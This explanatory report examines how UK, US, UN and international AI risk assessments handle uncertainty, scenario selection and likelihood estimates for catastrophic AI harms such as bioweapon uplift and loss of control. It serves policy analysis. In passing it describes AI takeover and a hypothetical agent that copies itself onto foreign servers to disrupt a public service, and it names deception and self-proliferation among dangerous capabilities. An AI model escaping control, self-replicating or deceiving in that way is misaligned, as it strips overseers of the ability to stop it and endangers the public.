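# How government risk assessments treat uncertainty and research needs for catastrophic AI risks

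## What official AI risk assessments are and what they are asked to do

An official AI risk assessment is a document in which a government, or a body set up by governments, describes what could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI), how bad it would be and, where possible, how likely it is. Some of these documents cover AI alongside floods and pandemics, and others cover only AI. This report is about catastrophic harms, meaning those on a national or global scale that involve mass deaths or lasting damage to society. Someone might use an AI system to help make a pathogen or attack a power grid. AI systems might also come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, which assessors call loss of control. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, so assessors have no past cases to count and rely on laboratory tests, theory and expert opinion instead.

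In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 scientists and other experts, reported that AI is progressively lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy engineered biological agents. It added that the extent of this risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood. The panel listed this among its evidence gaps, or questions that current research cannot answer, which suggests a need for more study. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that multiple developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that these models would help novices develop weapons. Similar uncertainty led to a research question in one case and a protective measure in the other,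 and acknowledging it does not determine which response should follow.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In ordinary official use, "risk" covers any possible harm. Analysts also use the word more narrowly, for cases in which they know the possible outcomes and can defend a probability for each. Some AI questions come close to this narrower sense. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent, a system that acts with limited human oversight, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A company with code similar to the competition's can use that observed rate as a rough estimate of the chance that a similar agent would find a given flaw in its own products, though the estimate may be well off.

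Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are clear, but there is too little evidence to determine their probabilities. One example is whether a current AI model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools such as internet search. They know roughly how to measure it, which is to give two groups of novices the same laboratory task, one group with the model and the other with a search engine. They do not yet have enough evidence for a dependable estimate.

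Deep uncertainty is worse, because experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. The pace of AI progress up to 2030 is an example. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress will slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Each of these futures rests on a different account of what drives progress, and a larger sample of today's models would not show which account is right. Any estimate of the chance of losing control of AI is also deeply uncertain, since that chance depends on how capable the systems become.

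It also matters whether research could remove the uncertainty or only time will. The biological finding contains both kinds. An experiment could show within months how much a current model helps a novice. But how much the models of 2029 will help depends on systems that nobody has built, and whether some group will try to use them depends on decisions its members have not made. Researchers can narrow the range of possibilities by tracking trends and studying past attacks, but no study commissioned today can observe either thing directly. Assessors who call for more research seldom say whether they mean questions that research could answer now or questions that will largely have to wait.

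### What is known, and what to do about it

The practice of separating what is known about a hazard from what to do about it predates AI policy. Its standard reference is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book. Congress ordered the study after disputes over how federal agencies handled saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other suspected health hazards. Some critics wanted to move the scientific work from the regulators to a separate organisation.

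The National Academies book that opens with the chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* defines risk assessment as the use of the factual base to define the health effects of exposure to hazardous materials and situations. It defines risk management as the process of weighing policy alternatives and selecting a regulatory action, which also involves engineering data and social, economic and political concerns. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable and whether the cost of controlling it is reasonable requires value judgements, which the chapter assigns to risk management.

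A full assessment under this scheme has four steps. Assessors establish whether a chemical causes the harm (hazard identification), how the chance of harm grows with the dose, and how much of the chemical people encounter. They then combine these results into a description of the overall risk and its uncertainties. To assess the risk from AI and biological weapons, they would first find out whether a model can help develop such weapons. The later steps are harder to apply because AI capability has no unit comparable to the milligrams used to measure a chemical dose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes evaluation and measurement in this field as "critically underdeveloped".

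The committee recognised that assessment involves judgement, as its example of cancer risk shows. Regulators were often concerned with risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, but the largest animal study on record, which used 24,000 animals, was designed only to measure the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. To estimate the smaller risks, assessors fitted a mathematical curve to the animal data and extended it to lower doses. Several curves fitted the data reasonably well but diverged in the range regulators cared about. The committee thought an experiment large enough to tell them apart was probably impossible. Biology could rule out some of the curves, but someone still had to choose among the rest.

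The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the manager's policy judgements, and wanted agencies to state the basis for them in writing. AI assessors face a similar choice whenever they extend the results of a short test to what a determined group might manage over a year, because the test data alone cannot support that conclusion.

Summaries of the 1983 argument tend to omit two other points. An agency could regulate after hazard identification alone, without completing all four steps, if policy or statute favored doing so. The committee also accepted indirect evidence, such as animal tests, partly because it did not want society to release new substances and learn years later that they were powerful carcinogens.

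The second is that the committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between the two activities without isolating them from each other. It advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, arguing that this would make assessors less responsive to regulators' needs and would add nothing to the knowledge base, whose "sparseness and uncertainty" it regarded as the basic problem. D. Warner North, who had sat on the committee, argued similarly ten years later in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the remedy was a better process, not new institutional arrangements. The international AI assessments are produced outside any regulator, since no international AI regulator exists, but the committee's worry about responsiveness still applies to them.

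The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* describes the 1983 framework as made up of research, risk assessment and risk management. The original committee also wanted a standing board on assessment methods, whose duties would include identifying research needs. Naming open questions is therefore part of the assessor's job, while choosing protective measures is the manager's. This division explains much of how AI assessments end. Authors instructed to assess risks can close with a list of evidence gaps, but they would exceed their remit if they demanded that governments restrict a technology. A call for research in such a document is not a sign that its authors considered protective measures and found them unnecessary, because they may have had no authority to consider them.

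### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues organise their report around what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data can "leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". But they also warn in the summary that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", and in the introduction they go further, writing that early measures may be "ineffective or even harmful".

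Suppose a legislature had written a rule that applied only to models whose initial training used a great deal of computing power. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The rule would therefore miss some of the progress that worried its drafters. By then, it would also be entrenched, because companies and officials would have built their procedures around it.

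Waiting is risky because AI capabilities can advance substantially between assessments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year, the interval between annual assessments. Publication adds further delay. The report by Bengio and colleagues came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence from before December 2025.

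The UN panel uses the phrase and cites Bengio and colleagues for it, but its version of the dilemma omits the damage that a hasty rule could do. In the panel's version, policymakers must either decide now "with insufficient scientific grounding" or wait until it might be too late to intervene. A reader who saw only this wording might think that early action is at worst ill-informed, and so favour it more than Bengio and colleagues' account warrants.

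Governments at the summit that launched the International AI Safety Report wanted a clear understanding of AI risks so that institutions could act in proportion to each risk's severity and likelihood. For a deeply uncertain risk, nobody can give a likelihood that other experts will accept, so the aim of acting in proportion gives institutions little guidance.

Bengio and colleagues chose to focus their second report on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. They say there is now robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media and from cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The uncertainty throughout their report is therefore partly a result of this focus and can't be generalized to AI research as a whole.

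### The main assessments

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content.

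The UN panel has a more formal origin. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require it to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The resolution passed without a vote in August 2025, though the United States later objected to the panel. The Inquirer quotes an American official as saying that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The resolution also confines the panel to the non-military domain. Its findings on biological misuse therefore cover non-state actors but not a state's military programme, even if the pathogen is the same.

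The panel's July 2026 document is preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. When the panel released the preliminary document, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), the kind of conclusion that the panel's terms did not allow it to draw.

National governments produce their own assessments. Britain's National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, while its Chronic Risks Analysis covers long-term problems that erode security or welfare. For the register, officials plan against a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe plausible version of a risk. In the United States, Congress passed a law on global catastrophic risks in 2022, and the Department of Homeland Security then commissioned RAND, a research institute, to assess those risks, including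 AI.

| Assessment | Who commissioned it | Date | Period covered | Method | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | UK government | 2025 edition | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | Officials and experts rate the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst-case scenario | Not its purpose; it informs emergency planning |
| Chronic Risks Analysis | UK government | 2025 | Long term | Officials and experts describe how each problem develops and what it affects | Not its purpose; it informs long-term planning |
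| RAND's global catastrophic risk assessment | US Department of Homeland Security, under a 2022 law | 2024 | Chiefly the coming decade | Review of published research, with expert judgement | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | February 2026 | Evidence from before December 2025, with a look ahead to 2030 | Synthesis of research with guidance from over 100 experts, and outside review | No specific recommendations |
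| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, preliminary report | UN General Assembly | July 2026 | Evidence to mid-2026, with no fixed forecast period | Synthesis of existing research, on which 40 members reached broad consensus | No |

The assessments in the last two rows are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers on the report, are also members of the panel, and the panel cites the report in its findings. A gap in the evidence that both documents record should therefore count for rather less than one that two separate groups found independently.

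## Which AI risks are assessed, and over what period

Officials must decide whether a risk belongs in their assessment before they weigh the evidence about it. Britain's National Risk Register is a useful example because the government publishes its rules for inclusion. The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that ministries and local emergency planners use. The register first came out in 2008, and since 2023 it has followed the structure and method of the classified version, but without the information officials consider too sensitive to publish.

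### How a risk gets into the register

A risk qualifies for the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) if it is acute rather than chronic and would have a substantial impact on the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. Officials consult experts in government, universities and industry to identify candidate risks. A department or other public body then takes responsibility for each risk and assesses its likelihood and impact.

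Each entry needs a reasonable worst-case scenario, which officials choose after discarding the highly unlikely versions of an event. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one of the new scenarios for 2026, in which an attacker installs destructive malware in the systems that run a water company's equipment. The company can no longer monitor or control the equipment, a large population loses its water and wastewater services, and recovery takes several months. This detail lets officials estimate casualties and lets a water company test its plans. Officials put the likelihood at 5–25% and rate the impact "moderate", the middle of five levels, which allows for up to 200 deaths.

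That likelihood applies to the next two years, the period officials use for all malicious risks. For accidents and natural hazards, they look five years ahead. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period is shorter for malicious risks because those threats change quickly. An estimate made in July 2026 for an AI-assisted attack therefore runs only to the middle of 2028 and doesn't cover what models in 2029 might enable an attacker to do. Officials can update the estimate later, because since the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) they have been able to reassess a single risk whenever the evidence changes. But a two-year estimate is of little use for preparations that take longer than two years.

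Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy, and base the impact score on the most severe consequences. A national power outage gets the top score of 5, or "catastrophic". An event that killed most of the population would also score 5, so a minister could not tell from the score alone which of the two needed more attention.

Panels of experts from inside and outside government then review the work. Each panel has an independent chair, according to a progress report on the government's resilience plans (UK Government, 2026). The history of the pandemic entry suggests why outside challenge matters. Before 2023, officials correctly judged a pandemic to be one of the most serious risks facing the country, but they based their scenario on influenza and assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. That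 scenario narrowed their planning, and after COVID-19 they replaced it with a more general one. They now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread.

### Why AI counts as a chronic risk

The 2023 and 2025 registers each contain 89 risks, none of which is about AI itself. In his foreword to the 2023 edition, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said AI brings opportunities and "a number of risks". Officials treated AI as a chronic risk in both editions, and in 2023 they decided to keep chronic risks out of the main list.

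The UK government said it separated out chronic risks because people who plan for emergencies find a list of discrete events easier to use, and because chronic risks need their own process. That process produced the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, which adds that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, enduring problems. For example, it would make little sense to ask for the chance that climate change will "happen" in the next five years.

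The division works well for climate change. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a chapter on the long-term trend, and the register has separate entries for the emergencies that climate change makes worse, such as heatwaves, storms, droughts, wildfires and floods. The register also includes some emergencies that AI could worsen, such as an attack on the electricity network, which is listed whether or not the attacker uses AI. Loss of control over AI is also a possible emergency, but neither the 2023 nor the 2025 edition has an entry for it.

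### The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science identified 26 chronic risks and gave AI four pages. They chose to focus on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks, but much of the entry concerns harms that do not depend on the most capable models. It covers biased decisions, privacy and copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation, energy use, and the effect of automation on jobs and tax revenue. It also covers the risk that AI will enable cyber attacks by people who could not previously carry them out.

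The register mentions the use of AI for biological weapons only once, in a diagram that links AI to other risks. A note that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons" connects AI to the register's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The entry contains no evidence on how much a model helps and no date by which the danger might become serious.

The two "longer-term uncertainties" are how many jobs AI will displace and create, and whether an arms race will develop in which countries pursue economic and military advantage and find it harder to agree on how to manage misuse. Officials call for monitoring of employment trends, but they set out no research that would settle either question. They describe possible futures without identifying which uncertainties could be reduced.

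The three examples of mitigation are the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government; an AI laboratory in the National Health Service; and a laboratory for AI security research. All three are for research, advice or collaboration, and none restricts what a developer may release. Officials caution that their examples may not represent current policy, so the lack of regulation among them does not show that officials had rejected it.

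Loss of control does not appear in the entry. The closest phrase is in the definition, where officials list "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges of rapid progress. This describes a condition in which an accident becomes more likely but does not describe the accident itself, so a planner could not work out from it what might go wrong, how quickly, or who would need to respond.

Officials could have listed loss of control even if they had not finished analysing it. The 26 risks include the use of end-to-end encryption, which has no chapter because, according to a footnote, the risk is evolving rapidly and analysis of its implications is under review. A similar entry for loss of control would at least have let readers know that the government considered it a risk and was still assessing it.

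The entry may also have to last a long time. Eight of its 14 references date from 2023 or earlier, including its sources on what AI systems can do. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced the document, promised a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could run until 2029. The UN panel cites a doubling every four to seven months in the length of software task that AI can complete. At that rate, the length would double roughly seven to twelve times between editions. Officials can now update the register as often as they need to, so it would suit a technology changing that fast much better.

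### AI in the 2026 register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, contains 95 risks. It adds seven and removes one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The accompanying guide describes new entries on cyber attacks against water and data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a widespread digital failure, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. Defence Online (2026) also counts among the seven a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide does not name. No account of the additions includes loss of control over AI, and the 2025 list had no such entry, so the 2026 register appears to have none.

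Officials write in the guide that they continue to monitor how AI affects the risks already in the register. They give the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and allowing less skilled attackers to carry them out. They also repeat that AI is a chronic risk and needs a separate method. However, at every update, the owner of each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it and make it worse.

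This arrangement makes sense for cyber attacks. Officials estimate the likelihood of a malicious risk from attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The owner of the water entry can ask whether AI has made attackers more capable, and raise the score if it has. The owner of an entry on biological attack can do the same with new findings on uplift. The drawback is that a single number combines AI's effect with everything else. A reader who sees a likelihood of 5–25% cannot tell whether AI added a great deal to the danger or almost nothing, and so cannot judge how far a better study of AI's contribution might change the score.

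Loss of control fits this arrangement badly. Officials can describe AI as worsening widespread fraud or a cyber attack because those risks already have entries and owners. If an AI system causes an emergency without an attacker, there may be no existing entry to adjust.

Ministers have described AI in similar terms. When Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, introduced the 2026 changes, he spoke of new ways for criminals to carry out cyber attacks and of "huge opportunities" for the economy and security. The UK Government's progress report, published the same day, discusses AI among longer-term challenges. The concerns it lists are the economy, jobs, social trust, deepfakes and attacks on supply chains.

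### What ministers said about loss of control

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office in a written question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, which the current one omits. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the question from the parliamentary record.

Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February 2026 without committing either way. According to Parallel Parliament's copy of the answer, he wrote that officials keep all the risks under review so that they are "the most appropriate scenarios to inform emergency preparedness and resilience activity". He said that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that DSIT, the science department, has its own AI risk register, which covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including loss-of-control scenarios.

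So at least one department has written such scenarios down. Jarvis did not describe them, give their likelihood or impact, or indicate what period they cover. He also did not say whether outside experts review them, as they do for the national register. In a second question, DSIT itself was asked what assessment it had made of the risks from advanced AI. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department, wrote on 5 March, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament, that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative effects, and that the AI Security Institute studies "autonomous AI capabilities". He did not mention his department's register.

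The classified assessment could also contain more than the public one. Officials acknowledge in the guide that they do not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. The public register has no loss-of-control scenario for emergency planners outside government to use, but ministers may have one.

### What follows from having no scenario

Officials score the likelihood of scenarios, so they can't score a risk that has no scenario. They also use the classified assessment to develop plans for the most severe risks, so a risk missing from it is unlikely to get its own plan through this process. General preparation may still help, because the government maintains capabilities for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and uses them whatever the cause. For example, hospitals would still have their generators if an AI system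 outside anyone's control shut down a power network.

There is a good argument for leaving loss of control out of a risk register used for planning. A local council can prepare for a week without electricity, but it can do nothing specific about an AI system that is out of human control, and a register full of events its readers cannot influence would be less useful to them. Adding a risk just to acknowledge its importance would also defeat the purpose of a planning document.

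Yet the register distinguishes between causes when they need different responses. It has separate entries for conventional and cyber attacks on gas infrastructure, although both could leave the same homes without heating. An AI system that was still active would also need its own response. Someone would have to find where it was running, establish who had the authority to order a shutdown, and persuade companies to cooperate, some of them probably abroad. Generators and emergency water supplies would not help with these tasks. Local councils have no part in these decisions, but national officials do, and they also plan from the classified assessment.

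A shortage of evidence may also explain the omission, though officials have included other risks despite limited evidence. The register includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. Its scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, and the register rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%. Officials can base that likelihood on earlier pandemics, but they have no comparable history for loss of control, so an estimate for it would be much less reliable. However, they do not always require a precise number. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new digital failure entry has a likelihood of 1% to more than 25% and an impact ranging from moderate to catastrophic. In 2025, officials kept the entry on malicious drones but removed the chart that showed its score.

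The more serious difficulty is deciding on the worst plausible case. Some experts think that loss of control could end in human extinction, and others doubt that it could happen at all, so experts told to discard highly unlikely versions would arrive at entirely different scenarios. Officials would also have to choose between their method for malicious risks, which starts from an attacker's intentions, and their method for accidents, which relies on data and modelling that are scarce for loss of control.

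Officials could make the task easier by starting with a smaller scenario, such as an AI agent that copies itself onto servers in several countries and disrupts a British public service for a week before engineers remove it. Experts who disagree about extinction might still agree that this scenario was worth an exercise to test whether officials knew whom to call. The scenario would provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, however, and officials would have to make that clear.

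### The opposite choice

The International AI Safety Report covers loss of control. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to emerging risks because scientists understand those least. They treated uncertainty as a reason to study a risk, though it also makes a risk hard to place in the register. The UK government was involved in both documents. According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the UK commissioned the report, and the report's secretariat sits within the AI Security Institute.

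The register's scope suits emergency planners, who need an event to prepare for, while the scientific report's scope suits governments deciding what to fund or regulate, which need to know where the science is incomplete. The register's omission of loss of control does not imply that the risk is small, nor does its inclusion in the scientific report imply that the risk is large, because both reflect decisions about scope made before any likelihood was assessed. The scientific report supplies evidence rather than emergency scenarios, so before planners could use its findings on loss of control, someone in government would have to turn them into an event with a location, a duration and a number of casualties.

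## Estimating likelihood without a track record

Once officials have a scenario, they estimate its likelihood and the harm it would do, then plot it on a grid. For floods and heatwaves, they can start from decades of records, but no such records exist for an AI catastrophe. British officials would still need a number for its likelihood to plot it. The RAND team that assessed catastrophic risks for the US government chose not to give a probability for AI, while other researchers have asked panels of experts for their best guesses.

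### The likelihood and impact matrix

Officials score likelihood and impact separately, each from 1 to 5. The table shows the likelihood bands beside two of the impact measures from the UK Government's 2025 register.

| Score | Likelihood: chance of the scenario occurring at least once in the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
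| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step to the right on the matrix means a risk is roughly five times as likely. The top band starts at only 25% because officials consider every risk in the assessment fairly unlikely.

The likelihood is estimated for the reasonable worst-case scenario, not for the risk in general. An attack that cuts off a town's water for a day is more likely than one that cuts it off for months, so officials who chose the milder scenario would move the risk's dot right and down on the matrix without having learned anything new. The dot's position also depends on how many years the estimate covers. If an attack has a 12% chance of happening within two years and the danger stays constant, its chance over five years is about 27%, which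 moves it from band 4 to band 5. Yet officials plot two-year estimates for attacks and five-year estimates for accidents on the same matrix.

Officials also rate their confidence in each score. They consider the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the result. On the page for each risk, they draw lines from the dot to show the uncertainty. The main matrix, where readers compare risks, shows only numbered positions. Some positions represent a group of sensitive risks and show the average of the group's scores.

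### Five experts and one dot

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a particular AI-assisted attack will happen within two years, and their answers are 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.8%, 3% and 10%. These estimates span four of the five bands, from band 1 to band 4. Three officials with the same estimates could each put the dot in a different band. One who takes the median, 0.8%, will put it in band 2. One who takes the average, 2.8%, will put it in band 3. One who thinks the most worried expert knows the subject best will put it in band 4.

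A reader who sees the dot in band 3 can't tell whether the experts disagreed by a factor of a hundred or all said 2.8%. Disagreement that large affects how much it makes sense to spend on a safeguard. If the attack would kill a million people, the lowest estimate implies 1,000 deaths on average and the highest implies 100,000. A safeguard that halved the likelihood would save 500 lives on average under the lowest estimate and 50,000 under the highest.

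A line from 0.1% to 10% would show readers that the experts disagree, but not why. The experts might differ over something a laboratory test could settle, such as how much a model helps a novice, or over whether anyone will attempt the attack. The line would also look the same if four experts had said 0.1% and only one had said 10%.

The digital failure entry in the 2026 register has a likelihood range from band 3 to band 5, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the matrix in the UK Government's guide shows the entry as a single number, in the box for a 5–25% likelihood and a "significant" impact.

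### RAND's assessment for the US government

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) reproduces the Act's definitions, under which an existential risk could end in human extinction and a global catastrophic risk involves events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation. The Act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians in such events and a national exercise to test it.

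Congress asked for estimates of likelihood where feasible and credible. It also asked what limits such assessments and how future research could overcome those limits, so the resulting report identifies research needs at Congress's request. The Act separately calls for an assessment of whether each risk will rise or fall in the next decade.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) comes from a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. It summarises the evidence in the unclassified literature on six hazards. Its scale for deaths starts far above the British one. The lowest category is "millions or fewer", so an event that killed a million people would fall in that category but score 5 on the British scale.

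| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | About 1 in 15,000 each year | Clear evidence of past eruptions, with gaps on timing and global effects | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized devastation about every 100 years; global devastation about every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
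| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Robust for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
| Severe pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Increasing |
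| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling | Increasing in one table, too uncertain to determine in the text |

Willis and colleagues write that the uncertainties about AI are too large to determine with any confidence how the risk will change, but in a table on the same page they mark it as increasing. These two judgments are hard to reconcile, and a reader who consults only the table will be more confident than the text justifies.

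RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* promises likelihoods only "where feasible", and includes a section explaining why probabilities are not its main product. One reason is the lack of evidence. RAND's team thinks structured expert polls would probably be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks, and it would have low confidence in a probability from any source for the foreseeable future.

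The other reason is that comparing probabilities based on different kinds of evidence can mislead. Geologists used the dates of past eruptions to estimate the yearly chance of a supervolcanic eruption, which works out to about 0.2% over 30 years. Comparing that with a 5% figure from a survey of AI researchers would suggest that AI is 25 times as dangerous, although the survey figure is only an opinion. Willis and colleagues concluded that ranking the six hazards by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

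They also warn that low confidence does not mean low probability. An assessor with low confidence expects that the current understanding could easily change, which could raise or lower the estimated probability.

They call uncertainty "aleatory" when research could resolve it and "epistemic" when the answer can't be known, as with the true chance of nuclear war. Statisticians usually use the words almost the other way round. To them, epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which study can reduce, and aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. A reader who assumes the usual meanings could mistake the unanswerable questions for the ones worth funding.

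### What RAND concluded about AI

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, because it has no physical force of its own comparable to an explosion or an infection. They say this can happen when people use AI to deliberately cause a catastrophe, or when AI systems that people rely on pursue the wrong goals or fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The nuclear discussion covers several paths. The simplest, which the team considers the least likely, is that a badly designed system inside nuclear command and control causes a detonation that no human intended. The team thinks AI is much more likely to contribute to a human mistake, for example by wrongly reporting an incoming strike to a leader who then orders retaliation. A government might also start a war on purpose because it overestimates its ability to use AI to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.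 The team ranks some of these paths by likelihood but gives no probabilities, and it says there is no credible probability of global nuclear war that could be adjusted for AI's effect.

The team is concerned that AI could help someone design a pandemic pathogen. Its main example is a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the goal of a drug-discovery AI system to favour toxicity and used it to generate candidate chemical weapons. These molecules can't spread from person to person, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about pandemics. The team also cites a study in which a language model suggested a cover story for illicitly acquiring a pandemic agent, but cautions that an attacker would still need the equipment to make the agent and that the path from knowledge to practice is long.

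Willis and colleagues expect the risks to grow over the next decade as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. But they found inadequate evidence that AI's effect on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years, and "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur in that time. They consider the likelihood of a takeover within a century unknowable.

The team's own rule about low confidence means that the absence of compelling evidence does not show a takeover is improbable. The same chapter rates the evidence on AI as thin in every respect, and thin evidence would look much the same whether the danger was large or small. The chapter also dates from 2024 and discusses GPT-4 as a current system, so its assessment predates two years of rapid progress.

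The team does report other people's probabilities. In surveys of machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 found 2%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. If that 5% were spread evenly over 30 years, it would come to about 0.3% in any two-year period, which is band 2 on the British scale. An expert who expects nearly all the danger in the 2040s could also say 5% but put the next two years in band 1.

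Willis and colleagues conclude from the surveys that reducing the uncertainty requires more research. They also decline to discuss how society might recover from an AI catastrophe because, they say, too many possible paths remain undefined.

### Two expert panels

A Delphi study polls experts over several rounds. Participants answer anonymously and give reasons, then see the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that arose only because participants read a question differently.

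For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 international experts in late 2025. For 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations add no further safeguards for AI, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations".

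The panel estimated that, without further safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception and self-proliferation. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, followed by the concentration of power at 18.0%. With the safeguards, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%.

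These numbers are much higher than those in the surveys RAND cites, partly because the panel's definition of catastrophe was easier to meet. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of one year's world output and could come from a bad software failure in which hardly anyone died, so the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

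In the paper's summary, the scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which run up to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

The estimates are also hard to combine. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 89%. The risks clearly overlap, since a model that helped to make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If they overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. An official who wanted one number for AI would have to choose a figure between roughly 22% and 89%, because separate ratings of each risk do not determine the combined chance.

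Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval with each figure, which for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates can differ by much more, and the true value could lie outside the interval however many experts took part. Saeri and colleagues note that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

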